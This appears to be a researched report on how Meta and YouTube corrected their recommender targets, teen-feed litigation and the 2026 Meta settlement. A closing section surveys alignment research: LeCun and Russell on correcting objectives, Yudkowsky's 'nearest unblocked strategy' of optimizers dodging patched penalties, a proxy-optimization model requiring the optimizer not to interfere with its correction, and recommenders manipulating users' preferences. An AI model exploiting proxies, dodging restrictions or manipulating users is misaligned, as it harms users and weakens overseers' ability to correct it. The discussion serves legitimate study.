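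The argument about errors has independent support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which agreed that automated moderation had caused "all sorts of mistakes", including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). It also hoped that Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, and not only on hot-button American topics. But the argument applies mainly to removal, because people who look for a lawful post can still find it if Facebook ranks it lower, but not if Facebook wrongly deletes it.

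The best case against the ranking policy is that Meta's own research found most users did not want less politics, and that in Italy elected politicians lost most of their audience while fringe pages kept theirs. A policy with that effect is hard to defend. But Meta's research also suggested that it could have made a narrower change, which was to stop demoting politics as a subject without ranking political posts higher for starting arguments.

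The Psychology of Technology Institute's *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* describes the ranking changes as the least clear part of Meta's January announcement and probably the most important. Much of the public debate was about Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking programme. By one estimate, fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the United States in January 2020.

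Timing is the main evidence for political pressure. Meta began reducing politics weeks after the attack on the Capitol and the arrival of a Democratic administration, and it announced the reversal 13 days before Trump's second inauguration. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* presents the announcement as a political concession. Meta also knew by January 2023 at the latest that most users wanted as much civic content as before, or more, but it kept the policy for two more years and extended it to two more apps. If the company had simply been correcting a mistake, it could have done so much sooner. The election therefore explains the timing of the reversal better than the research does, although the research gave Meta a good reason to change course.

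New management is a weaker explanation, because Zuckerberg himself chose the harshest demotion in 2021, abandoned it in 2022 and announced the reversal in 2025. Kaplan's rise may still have mattered, since the policy team he once led had often rejected changes that Facebook's safety researchers wanted.

### Does YouTube still demote borderline videos?

YouTube considered strengthening its borderline policy before it began to say less about the policy. In February 2022 Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said the company had thought about disabling the share button on borderline videos or breaking links to them, which would have made them harder to spread on other sites (Tubefilter, 2022). Mohan worried that this might "go too far in restricting a viewer's freedoms".

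YouTube's public documents are now inconsistent about borderline content. On a page about harmful content that was still online in June 2025, YouTube said it was "committed to continuing our work to reduce recommendations of borderline content" and repeated its goal of keeping views from such recommendations below 0.5%. But the company's main page about its recommender explained the borderline policy in January 2022 and had new wording by May 2025. The 2026 version of YouTube's *Recommendations* does not mention borderline content.

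The new page describes much of the same system. YouTube still considers a channel's reputation and quality when deciding whom to show its videos to, and still uses outside evaluators. YouTube used to say that these evaluators judged whether a video was misleading or could cause harm. Now it says they help it understand how "an average viewer might perceive the content". YouTube may be describing the same work in friendlier terms, or it may be asking the evaluators something else.

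In its 2025 risk report to the European Union, Google writes that YouTube uses recommendations to promote "a healthier ecosystem" and to raise high-quality voices. It also calls keeping that ecosystem healthy "a business imperative". Google rates the risk from misleading information as elevated even after its precautions. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) points out that YouTube's assessment lists recommender safeguards without any data on whether they work.

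YouTube therefore probably still demotes some borderline videos, but outsiders cannot tell how many or by how much. It still cites the 70% fall it announced in 2019. Researchers could learn more by repeating Faddoul and colleagues' count of recommended conspiracy videos from 2018 to 2020.

### What YouTube stopped removing

Changes to YouTube's removal rules are easier to track because the company logs them publicly. In December 2020 it began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud had changed the result of that year's US presidential election. Afterwards, people shared far fewer videos containing election misinformation on Facebook and Twitter, according to a New York University study described by Tubefilter. YouTube later added elections in Germany and Brazil, but from 31 January 2025 the rule covered "the 2014, 2018, and 2022 Brazilian presidential elections only". The log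 does not record when YouTube removed the US election from the rule.

YouTube has both tightened and loosened its rules on health content. In September 2023 it began removing videos that promote harmful or ineffective cancer treatments, and in October 2025 it extended its rules to cover false claims that nicotine is not addictive. In March 2025 it merged its separate COVID-19 rules into its general medical policy, citing changes in health authorities' advice. In December 2025 it also spelled out exceptions for educational, artistic and public-interest videos to several rules, including those on misinformation (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

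Now that YouTube has narrowed its removal rule, a new video claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election can stay up, and its audience depends more on whether the recommender demotes it as borderline. It is unclear what counts as close to breaking a rule that no longer exists. The company can still demote false claims that break no rule, as it did with flat-Earth videos, but it has not said whether it does so with claims about past American elections.

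### Why clicks never came back

YouTube has never returned to maximizing clicks, the target it dropped in 2012. If anything, it has become stricter about the misleading thumbnails that prompted the change. In January 2025 it announced tougher enforcement, starting in India, against titles and thumbnails that advertise something the video doesn't contain.

The obvious reason YouTube kept its new target is that it helped the business. Daily views recovered, viewing time grew, and longer viewing suited advertising, so nobody at YouTube had much to gain by proposing a return to the old target. Meta's policy on political content, by contrast, reduced use of its platforms somewhat and earned the company little credit.

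Whether a correction lasted also depended partly on who lost out. Makers of misleading videos phoned YouTube to complain in 2012, but they could hardly defend tricking viewers in public. Meta's policy took audiences away from politicians and news organizations, who had a respectable complaint and the means to make it heard. Opponents could also easily describe Meta's policy as censorship because it applied to one subject, whereas YouTube's switch to watch time applied to every video.

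YouTube's switch to watch time would also have been harder to undo, because the company built its later models, goals and experiments around it, while Meta could restore political content by deleting an exception. But how easily a correction can be undone probably matters less than how much it reduces user activity. Facebook stopped rewarding the angry reaction by changing only a weight, which it could have quickly reversed. The change had no measurable effect on how active people were, and Meta has given no sign of undoing it.

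## Have courts and regulators changed what teenagers' feeds optimize?

Platforms began changing teenagers' feeds before any court ordered them to. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok to see how its recommender learned their interests. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a program. That December the Journal reported that TikTok had sent tens of thousands of weight-loss videos to a dozen automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds. The same week, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos about topics such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups.

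YouTube took a similar step for American teenagers in November 2023, when it began limiting repeated recommendations of videos that idealize certain body weights, fitness levels or physical features, or that show intimidation and fights without physical contact. YouTube reasoned that one such video may be harmless, but a teenager who sees many of them may form a worse opinion of themselves.

### One diet video in five

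These measures act at the end of ranking, in the pass that already stops one author from filling the screen. Suppose a recommender scores three diet videos at 9, 8 and 7 for a teenager, a comedy clip at 6 and a football clip at 5. Without a limit, the three diet videos come first. If a rule allows only one diet video in any five, the teenager gets one of them, then the comedy, then the football. The recommender still predicts that diet videos would hold this teenager's attention best, and it uses the same scores to choose the replacements.

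A rule that reduces repetition can still leave a lot of exposure. A teenager who watches 200 short videos a day could still see 40 about dieting. A demotion would lower the score of every diet video, and a different objective might not rank them highly in the first place.

Spreading videos out is still a sensible response to a harm that comes from repetition. Demoting every video about mental distress would also hide the ones that help people. But the platform has to recognize the subject each time, and a determined viewer may still see many of these videos. In 2023, two years after TikTok's announcement, Amnesty International set up automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to them were about mental health and potentially harmful. Automated accounts focus on one interest more narrowly than people do, which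 is a weakness of both this test and the Journal's.

### Verdicts, findings and a refusal

Courts began to act in 2026 with two jury verdicts, neither of which required a change to a feed. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The next day, in the trial at which Goodrow testified, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million.

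On 10 July the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook breach the Digital Services Act through addictive design, citing their personalized recommenders as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Meta can contest the preliminary findings, which don't require it to change anything. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

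New Mexico's case then moved to remedies. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and display warnings. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that the safety measures run over five years. The order set no deadline for introducing them, and Meta said it would appeal.

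Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could spend ten hours a day on the apps for nine days before reaching it.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had also asked the court to order changes to Meta's recommendation systems. Judge Biedscheid declined, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He found that ordering them could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

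The law is unsettled. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not bar state claims about how Meta designed its products. On 5 August, the day before Biedscheid's order, a federal judge in a case about a California law ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. Meta had sued California over the "personalized feeds restrictions" in a state law, in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Such restrictions require a parent's consent before a minor gets a personalized feed, but they don't control what the feed maximizes once the parent agrees.

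### What Meta agreed to

The largest case ended in a settlement. In October 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in California, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled shortly after Adam Mosseri began testifying.

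On 26 August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment, a settlement enforceable as a court order. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

PPC Land goes through the agreement clause by clause. The main terms affecting what teenagers see, and for how long, are these:

| Term | Default or option | Effect on the personalized feed's ranking |
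|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Default; only a parent can loosen it | None |
| No access from midnight to 6 am, except to messages and settings | Default; only a parent can lift it | None |
| Non-personalized feed | Option for teenagers; parents can require it | Replaces it for those who switch |
| Autoplay off | Option for teenagers; parents can require it | None |
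| Like and reaction counts hidden | Default; only a parent can change it | None directly |
| Interruption of repeated sensitive content | Meta must maintain it | Breaks up runs of some subjects |

Meta must also mute most notifications at night and during school hours. It must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. The auditor, whom Meta and the states choose jointly, will receive data on how well the longer interruptions work.

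The agreement requires the non-personalized feed to show posts from accounts the teenager follows or has befriended, in chronological order. Meta must offer the switch to this feed within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer or make one more prominent. These prompts should reach many teenagers who would never find the option in a settings menu.

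The limits depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, because teenagers misclassified as adults can use the apps without them. Within a year, the commercial age checks Meta uses must misclassify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta's own methods may at first misclassify up to 14% and 7% of these groups. If Meta has not assessed an account owner's age after 14 days, the account counts as a teenager's, whatever age the owner gave.

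### No clause on the target

The personalized feed remains the default. No term governing what that feed maximizes appears in PPC Land's description, the summary in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), or the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Under the terms as described, Meta could rank a teenager's posts entirely by expected viewing time and still comply.

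The clause on repeated exposure comes closest to governing ranking. It covers what the agreement calls "Sensitive Aggregate Content", which includes discussion of nutrition, people's weight and fitness achievements, muscular physiques, some cosmetic procedures and personal accounts of mental distress. Like TikTok's and YouTube's measures, it addresses posts that are acceptable individually. According to the agreement, Instagram already has the measure, so the main change there is that Meta can no longer drop it. Facebook must have it by late February 2027.

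Two other provisions affect the recommender's inputs. Content settings for ages 13 and over keep some posts away from teenagers before ranking begins, and Meta is barred from using the data it keeps on children under 13 to optimize its algorithms. Neither provision changes what the recommender optimizes for 13- to 17-year-olds. Hidden like counts could affect the feed indirectly, because teenagers may press "like" differently when they can't see how many others have, but Meta still decides how much weight each like gets in ranking.

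The auditor is unlikely to check what the feed optimizes, because the agreement sets no standard for it. Meta must provide internal documents, data and access to its systems, but only where they are reasonably relevant to checking the required changes. The auditor can use that access to find out, for example, whether the two-hour limit works.

The settlement could have regulated what teenagers' feeds optimize. For example, it could have barred Meta from using predicted viewing time to rank posts in those feeds, or required it to give a minimum weight to whether teenagers would later say a post had been worth seeing. The constitutional doubts that stopped Biedscheid were less of an obstacle here because Meta agreed to the terms. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers complained the states had won concessions that courts would have struck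 down as direct orders. The negotiations were private, so it isn't known whether the states asked for a change to ranking.

### How a time limit changes the incentive

A time limit can make it less profitable to hold teenagers' attention, even if what the feed optimizes stays the same. In a hypothetical example, three teenagers would like to spend 30, 100 and 240 minutes a day on Instagram, and Meta finds a change to the feed that makes each of them want to spend 10% more.

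| Minutes wanted before the change | Extra minutes without a limit | Extra minutes with a two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 240 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 13 |

The change is now worth about a third as much to Meta, and all of the gain comes from the lighter users. It would still win an A/B test, so Meta would still have a reason to launch it. The limit removes the reward for keeping the heaviest user online longer, but it doesn't reward showing that user anything better during the first two hours.

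The agreement also exempts messaging from the time limit, along with any video of at least 22 minutes, unless it is a compilation or someone has padded it to reach that length. A teenager can therefore watch two hours of Reels (Instagram's short videos) and three exempt 25-minute videos, a total of three and a quarter hours, without exceeding the limit.

Once a teenager reaches the limit, Meta may not suggest long videos, messaging or another Meta app. The restriction applies only then, so the recommender could favour long videos earlier in the day, when they add viewing time without counting towards the limit. PPC Land calls this exemption "an explicit incentive" to move teenagers towards longer formats. A 25-minute documentary may do someone more good than fifty 30-second clips, so that isn't necessarily bad. The exemption may also make similar terms easier for YouTube to accept, because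 so much of its viewing is of longer videos. Still, it could give creators a reason to pad their videos, as YouTube's switch to watch time did for some in 2012, although this rule tries to exclude padding.

### Twelve billion, seventeen or eighteen

News reports gave different totals for the settlement because part of the money is conditional and Meta counts it differently from the states. PPC Land added up the payments listed in the agreement's exhibits:

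| Payment | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual instalments | 11.66 |
| States' legal and investigation costs | 0.08 |
| Settlement of separate claims about sharing Facebook users' data | 0.46 |
| **Guaranteed total** | **12.19** |
| Ten conditional instalments | 5.02 |
| **Maximum** | **17.21** |

The guaranteed items add up to slightly more than their stated total because of rounding. Meta instead announced about $18 billion, $12.7 billion of it guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. Texas probably explains at least part of the difference, because Meta counts 52 attorneys general, including Texas's, while the agreement lists 51 and names Texas only as a state that may still join. Meta has not published a calculation that reconciles the two totals.

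The guaranteed sum equals about 19 days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate it reported for the second quarter of 2026. It is a large penalty for past conduct but a poor incentive to change the feed, because Meta owes the same amount whatever the feed maximizes. Future lawsuits may matter more, because the settlement leaves in place the claims of individuals and school districts, who could still argue that the recommender harmed them.

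The conditional money depends on Meta's competitors. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent duties, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with independent certification, Meta's own limits tighten:

- The daily limit falls to one hour per app, with a maximum of two hours across Meta's apps.
- The night block grows from six hours to nine, running from 10 pm to 7 am.
- The time limits last for ten years instead of five.

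A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half of the daily allowance, while one who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would keep all of it.

The states can collect the extra $5.02 billion only if competitors with annual profits above $10 billion also owe comparable payments. Meta's public description of the agreement mentions only YouTube and TikTok, but under the agreement Snap has to adopt the limits too. Meta keeps the money if the conditions are never met.

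Meta has nonetheless urged YouTube and TikTok to join, arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". In the 2020 election experiment, people with chronological feeds spent more time on competing apps, which gives this some support. Meta also has a commercial interest in seeing its competitors restricted. Billions of dollars for the states now depend on whether they can secure similar terms from other companies. If a state gives a competitor an easier deal on time limits, it must ease Meta's terms to match.

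### Are limits enough?

In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), Meta and the states called the relief "substantial" and told the judge that it "directly addresses the violations alleged". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the settlement addressed the concerns "at the core of our lawsuit".

There is a good argument for default limits. The states complained of compulsive use, and a default limit reduces use whatever the feed optimizes. A teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can't lose sleep scrolling its feed. An auditor can verify a lockout far more easily than an improvement in the quality of recommendations. Limits also don't require anyone to agree on a better target for the feed, and the alternative targets, including survey answers, have their own faults.

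The limits should also be harder to reverse than Meta's earlier corrections. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that they are legally binding, not just company policy. Meta ended its reduction of political content with an announcement, but to drop the two-hour limit early, it would have to get the agreement changed or defy a court. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the settlement was "not perfect" but included "many of the protections we have been fighting for".

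The opposing case is that the judgment limits time on the feed but lets Meta keep the same formula for choosing what to show, subject to its content rules. Two hours is enough time for 240 clips of 30 seconds each. ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reported criticism of the deal the day after the judge approved it. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that parents can require the chronological feed rather than leave it optional, but this helps only teenagers whose parents use the supervision tools.

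Bonta's own announcement supports this objection. It contrasts the non-personalized feed with one whose algorithm targets teenagers with content "aimed to keep them endlessly scrolling". If that description is fair, the settlement leaves teenagers with a feed designed for endless scrolling unless they or their parents switch it off.

Limits are probably the more dependable remedy for lost sleep and long hours, and they can work even if Meta never changes what its feed optimizes. They are much weaker against a feed that fills with dieting videos, because a teenager can see plenty of those in two hours. The clause on sensitive content is meant to address this, but its effect will depend on how well Meta recognizes such posts and how often it interrupts them. PPC Land's account of the clause gives no maximum number or share of such posts.

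The settlement may matter beyond the states that signed it. Stonelake (2026), in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law*, argues that it proves the requirements are feasible, although a law that imposed them broadly might not survive constitutional review. Stonelake is a former Meta marketing director who is suing the company. The feasibility argument is convincing for lockouts and chronological feeds, which Meta has agreed to build. It doesn't show whether a company could optimize a teenagers' feed for a different target, because nobody required Meta to try.

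### The first changes arrive

Instagram announced the first changes in early December 2026, before the deadline at the end of the month. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that teenagers can now choose a feed of only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. They can still open the algorithmic "For You" feed. According to Instagram's help page, more protections will follow in 2027.

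Bell (2026) reported in Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that adults don't get the new option. According to the version Ammon News reprinted as *US teens, and only teens, can have a ‘Following’ feed*, the change applies in "most" states, and Meta made similar changes on Facebook.

The reports disagree about who can make the chronological feed the default. In the Engadget story, only a supervising parent can. Hutchinson writes that parents can "also" choose it, which suggests that teenagers can set the default themselves. The agreement requires Meta to give teenagers that choice. If the Engadget version is right, a teenager without a supervising parent has to select the chronological feed again on each visit, and Meta has not yet fully complied with the agreement.

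It is too early to say whether any of this has changed how teenagers use the apps. The auditor's first public summary is due in late 2027 at the earliest. The most useful figure would be the share of teenagers who switch when prompted and are still using the chronological feed months later. Time on the apps should also fall among those who switch, but comparing them with teenagers who stay on the algorithmic feed would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

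### Australia considers everyone's default

Australia's government has proposed giving adults as well as teenagers more control over whether an algorithm selects the posts they see. The country already bars children under 16 from having social media accounts, and by August 2026 Meta had removed access to 756,000 accounts that it judged to belong to them.

Press accounts differ on how far the plan goes. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a plan to make algorithms "an opt-in option", with chronological feeds as the default. Other reports, including another by Hutchinson, describe a right to opt out. This difference could matter more than anything else in the law. If, hypothetically, only one user in ten changed the setting, an opt-out would move 10% of users to a chronological feed, while an opt-in would move 90%.

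Platforms reply that people say they want chronological feeds but use them less, by as much as half according to Mosseri. An opt-in rule would at least give platforms a new reason to improve their recommenders, because they would have to persuade people to turn them on. But people might turn them on for the same reasons they now find them hard to stop using, and the proposal, as Hutchinson describes it, would let each company decide what its recommender maximizes for those who do.

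## What have AI alignment researchers concluded from such corrections?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, disagree about whether the platforms' corrections are reassuring. Some of the best-known people in AI argued about this in autumn 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

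LeCun had just published an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador arguing that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover. He accepted that good objectives are hard to design and that nobody can predict everything a fixed set of incentives will do. He wrote that the remedy is to have a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. His example was his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years earlier.

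Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook had built the old objective into a system that reached billions of people, then dropped it because it was wrong. Russell assumed that the new objective was fixed too, and added that nobody could switch the system off because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximize profit. LeCun found the story "unremarkable" and wrote that bad side effects emerge and people take measures to correct them.

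LeCun expects people to correct an optimizer's target when they see bad results. Russell expects the new target to still differ from what people want, and a more powerful optimizer to exploit the difference. A company can also stop a correction partway when going further would hurt its other goals, as Facebook did when it limited its fix for reshares to political and health content.

LeCun's example looks worse in hindsight. When he gave it, Facebook employees had already spent about a year collecting evidence that the new target, meaningful social interactions, encouraged angry posts. LeCun may not have known this, and the public didn't learn it until 2021. A company can correct a target quickly only if the people who see the harm can get the attention of the people who set the target.

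### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, set out a more pessimistic view in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital. When a system searches for whatever scores best on some criterion, the best option may turn out to be harmful. If the designers add a penalty that rules it out, the system is likely to choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty, because whatever made the first option score well makes similar options score well too.

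In Yudkowsky's example, programmers build an AI to maximize human happiness, and it plans to give people heroin. They penalize that. As the AI grows more capable, it plans to use cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on any list, then to pay humans to administer heroin. Each patch works until the AI can consider an option the patch doesn't cover.

The argument applies only when the system searches for high-scoring options, the options are too varied for anyone to list all the bad ones, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Recommenders meet all three. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the problem is similar whether designers add a restriction or modify the reward, so it should apply to both YouTube's demotion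 of borderline videos and Facebook's new weights.

The platforms' experience only partly fits this argument. After YouTube's demotion, conspiracy recommendations shifted from some channels to others, as the argument predicts. But automated accounts that followed YouTube's later recommendations ended up with milder videos than people had chosen for themselves. The replacement has to share whatever made the blocked option score well, but that may not be what made it harmful. There is more reason to worry when the same feature does both, as with posts that collect comments because they start fights.

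People also did much of the searching for what the recommenders would reward. Some creators padded their videos to collect watch time, and a Polish party turned to negative posts. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in businesses that respond to a new law by doing the closest thing that is still legal.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied on the page that people were unlikely to build an AI that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". But that fairly describes a recommender that maximizes predicted viewing or satisfaction and marks down borderline videos. Christiano was discussing much more capable systems, but YouTube's example suggests that companies will use such a design if it works well enough for their current product.

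Yudkowsky's alternative is to permit only approved kinds of action, rather than everything except a list of forbidden ones. In 2018, YouTube's managers rejected a small step of this kind, a trending page limited to vetted news sources.

### When more optimization makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a related worry mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the optimizer a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the optimizer raises the proxy as far as the limits allow.

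Their own example is a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but can only put the first two into the proxy. A simpler version has two attributes, watch time x and well-being y, in arbitrary units:

total value = x + y, where x² + y² ≤ 100

The limit represents users' finite attention. Because of the squares, each extra unit of watch time takes away more well-being than the one before. The proxy contains only x.

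| Stage | Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Past the best point | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy works, and both watch time and total value rise. After total value peaks, it falls while watch time keeps rising, until people are worse off than when they started. A company that tracked only watch time would see steady improvement.

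Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could reduce it further to gain more of what the proxy measures. That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad. In the table, well-being stops at zero and total value at 10.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of total value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. As long as the proxy leaves something out, choosing different proxy attributes or using a better algorithm doesn't prevent this.

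### Why updating the target can work

LeCun's remedy also appears in the model. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off. To choose what goes into the proxy, the person compares each attribute's "sensitivity", the value gained for each unit of the limit used up:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is total value, C is the quantity the limit restricts, and sᵢ is the attribute. In the two-attribute example, the sensitivities are 1/(2x) and 1/(2y). At the start they are about 0.18 for watch time and 0.05 for well-being, so maximizing watch time is the right choice. Once x exceeds y, well-being has the higher sensitivity, so the person should change the target or stop.

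This works only if the company checks often enough to keep up with the optimizer. Suppose watch time rises by one unit a month. A company that checks monthly can stop within a month of the best point, with a total of about 14.1. If it first checks after eight months, the total is 10. If watch time rises by ten units a month, even the first monthly check comes too late.

The guarantee also requires that the optimizer not waste resources, meaning that it reduces well-being only to improve the proxy. Without that assumption, the only safe policy is to switch the optimizer off immediately. The optimizer also must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

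The model's hardest condition for a platform to meet is that the person can see every attribute, including those the proxy omits. Well-being is usually omitted because nobody can measure it well, so nobody can read the third column of the table either. Even Facebook's large survey about its 2018 change detected no effect on well-being. The model is therefore most encouraging about attributes that a company can measure but has left out of its proxy.

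The model describes what happens when a platform can no longer improve its recommendations without a lasting trade-off, but platforms aren't always at that limit. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos eventually raised watch time, so the company seems to have still had room to improve, and a correction like that is easy to keep.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table, however, an optimizer that had to keep well-being at 9.6 could not raise watch time, because the starting point already uses the whole budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this constraint with regular updates leads to the best possible state in theory, but they concede that both are hard to build.

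### Facebook and YouTube as examples

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, was more hopeful about the platforms, treating Facebook's meaningful social interactions and YouTube's satisfaction surveys as cases in which a large company had realigned a working optimizer. Both companies changed their product teams' goals as well as the ranking formula. The change in goals matters because a team judged on well-being might choose a remedy outside the formula, such as a chronological feed. Stray also observed that humans always supervise today's commercial systems and are "free to change the objective function as needed".

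Engagement fell at least temporarily at both Facebook and YouTube, which Stray took as evidence that major companies will accept such losses for social ends. That evidence now looks weaker, because the viewing Facebook gave up was among its least profitable and YouTube's watch time recovered.

Stray also criticized both companies because neither had reported consulting the people it meant to help or published an evaluation of the results. Both measured individual satisfaction, which can miss harm to a community or to people who don't use the product. Stray proposed that companies identify the affected community, choose a measure with its members, use that measure to guide managers or algorithms, and adjust it based on the results. Later, *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* cited the 2021 disclosures as showing that social media still harmed users' well-being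 in many ways three years after Facebook adopted its metric.

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that work on recommenders would also help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Both problems require methods for learning from scarce human feedback and resisting manipulation, and researchers can test ideas quickly on recommenders because billions of people already use them. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the figures meant anything.

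They also warned that success could create false confidence. If feeds came to seem benevolent, people might trust AI with more decisions, even if the methods stopped working above some level of capability. LeCun's argument that year was a mild example, since he cited a seriously flawed correction as evidence that correction works.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the evidence of harm from recommenders was weak, and that anyone mainly worried about AGI should work on AGI. Shah also described ways a better-sounding target could fail. For instance, a model trained on too few examples of people's considered judgements might give high scores to terrible posts unlike any in its training data. Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence was weak and later added a note to their article.

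A Netflix employee who works on its recommender raised a more basic objection, asking how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned. The employee added that Netflix should already want what its customers want, because it earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that good incentives are enough. It traces the problem to the assumption that what people do reveals what they want, an assumption that a well-meaning company can make as easily as a cynical one.

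Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), by a former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, recalls that each company's target caused a different problem. Watch time led to needlessly long videos at YouTube, engagement led to clickbait at Facebook, and favourites and replies led to toxic posts at Twitter. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in finding fault with behavioural targets, but the pattern matches the companies' own records.

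### Did recommenders change what people want?

Russell made a bolder claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If he is right, correcting a recommender is harder because the clicks and survey answers that guide the correction come from people whom the old system has already changed.

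zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that any existing one did. A commenter offered a simpler explanation. Extreme posts get clicks straight away, so the algorithm shows them, and some people become more extreme as a result.

An invented example shows where the two explanations differ. Posts of type A have a 50% chance of a click and don't change the user's tastes. The first post of type B has only a 40% chance, but it gives the user a taste for such posts, so later ones have a 70% chance. Over ten posts, type A gets 5 clicks on average, and type B gets 0.4 + (9 × 0.7) = 6.7. A recommender that maximizes only the next click shows A, while one that maximizes total clicks over the ten posts shows B and gets more clicks by changing the user's tastes. But if the first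 B post had a 60% chance of a click, both recommenders would show B, and an outsider could not tell them apart by watching what they showed.

Another commenter thought the algorithm's "intention" didn't matter if changing users was a good way to score well in training. A third noted that Facebook had tried handling its notifications with deep reinforcement learning, which can optimize over a sequence of steps.

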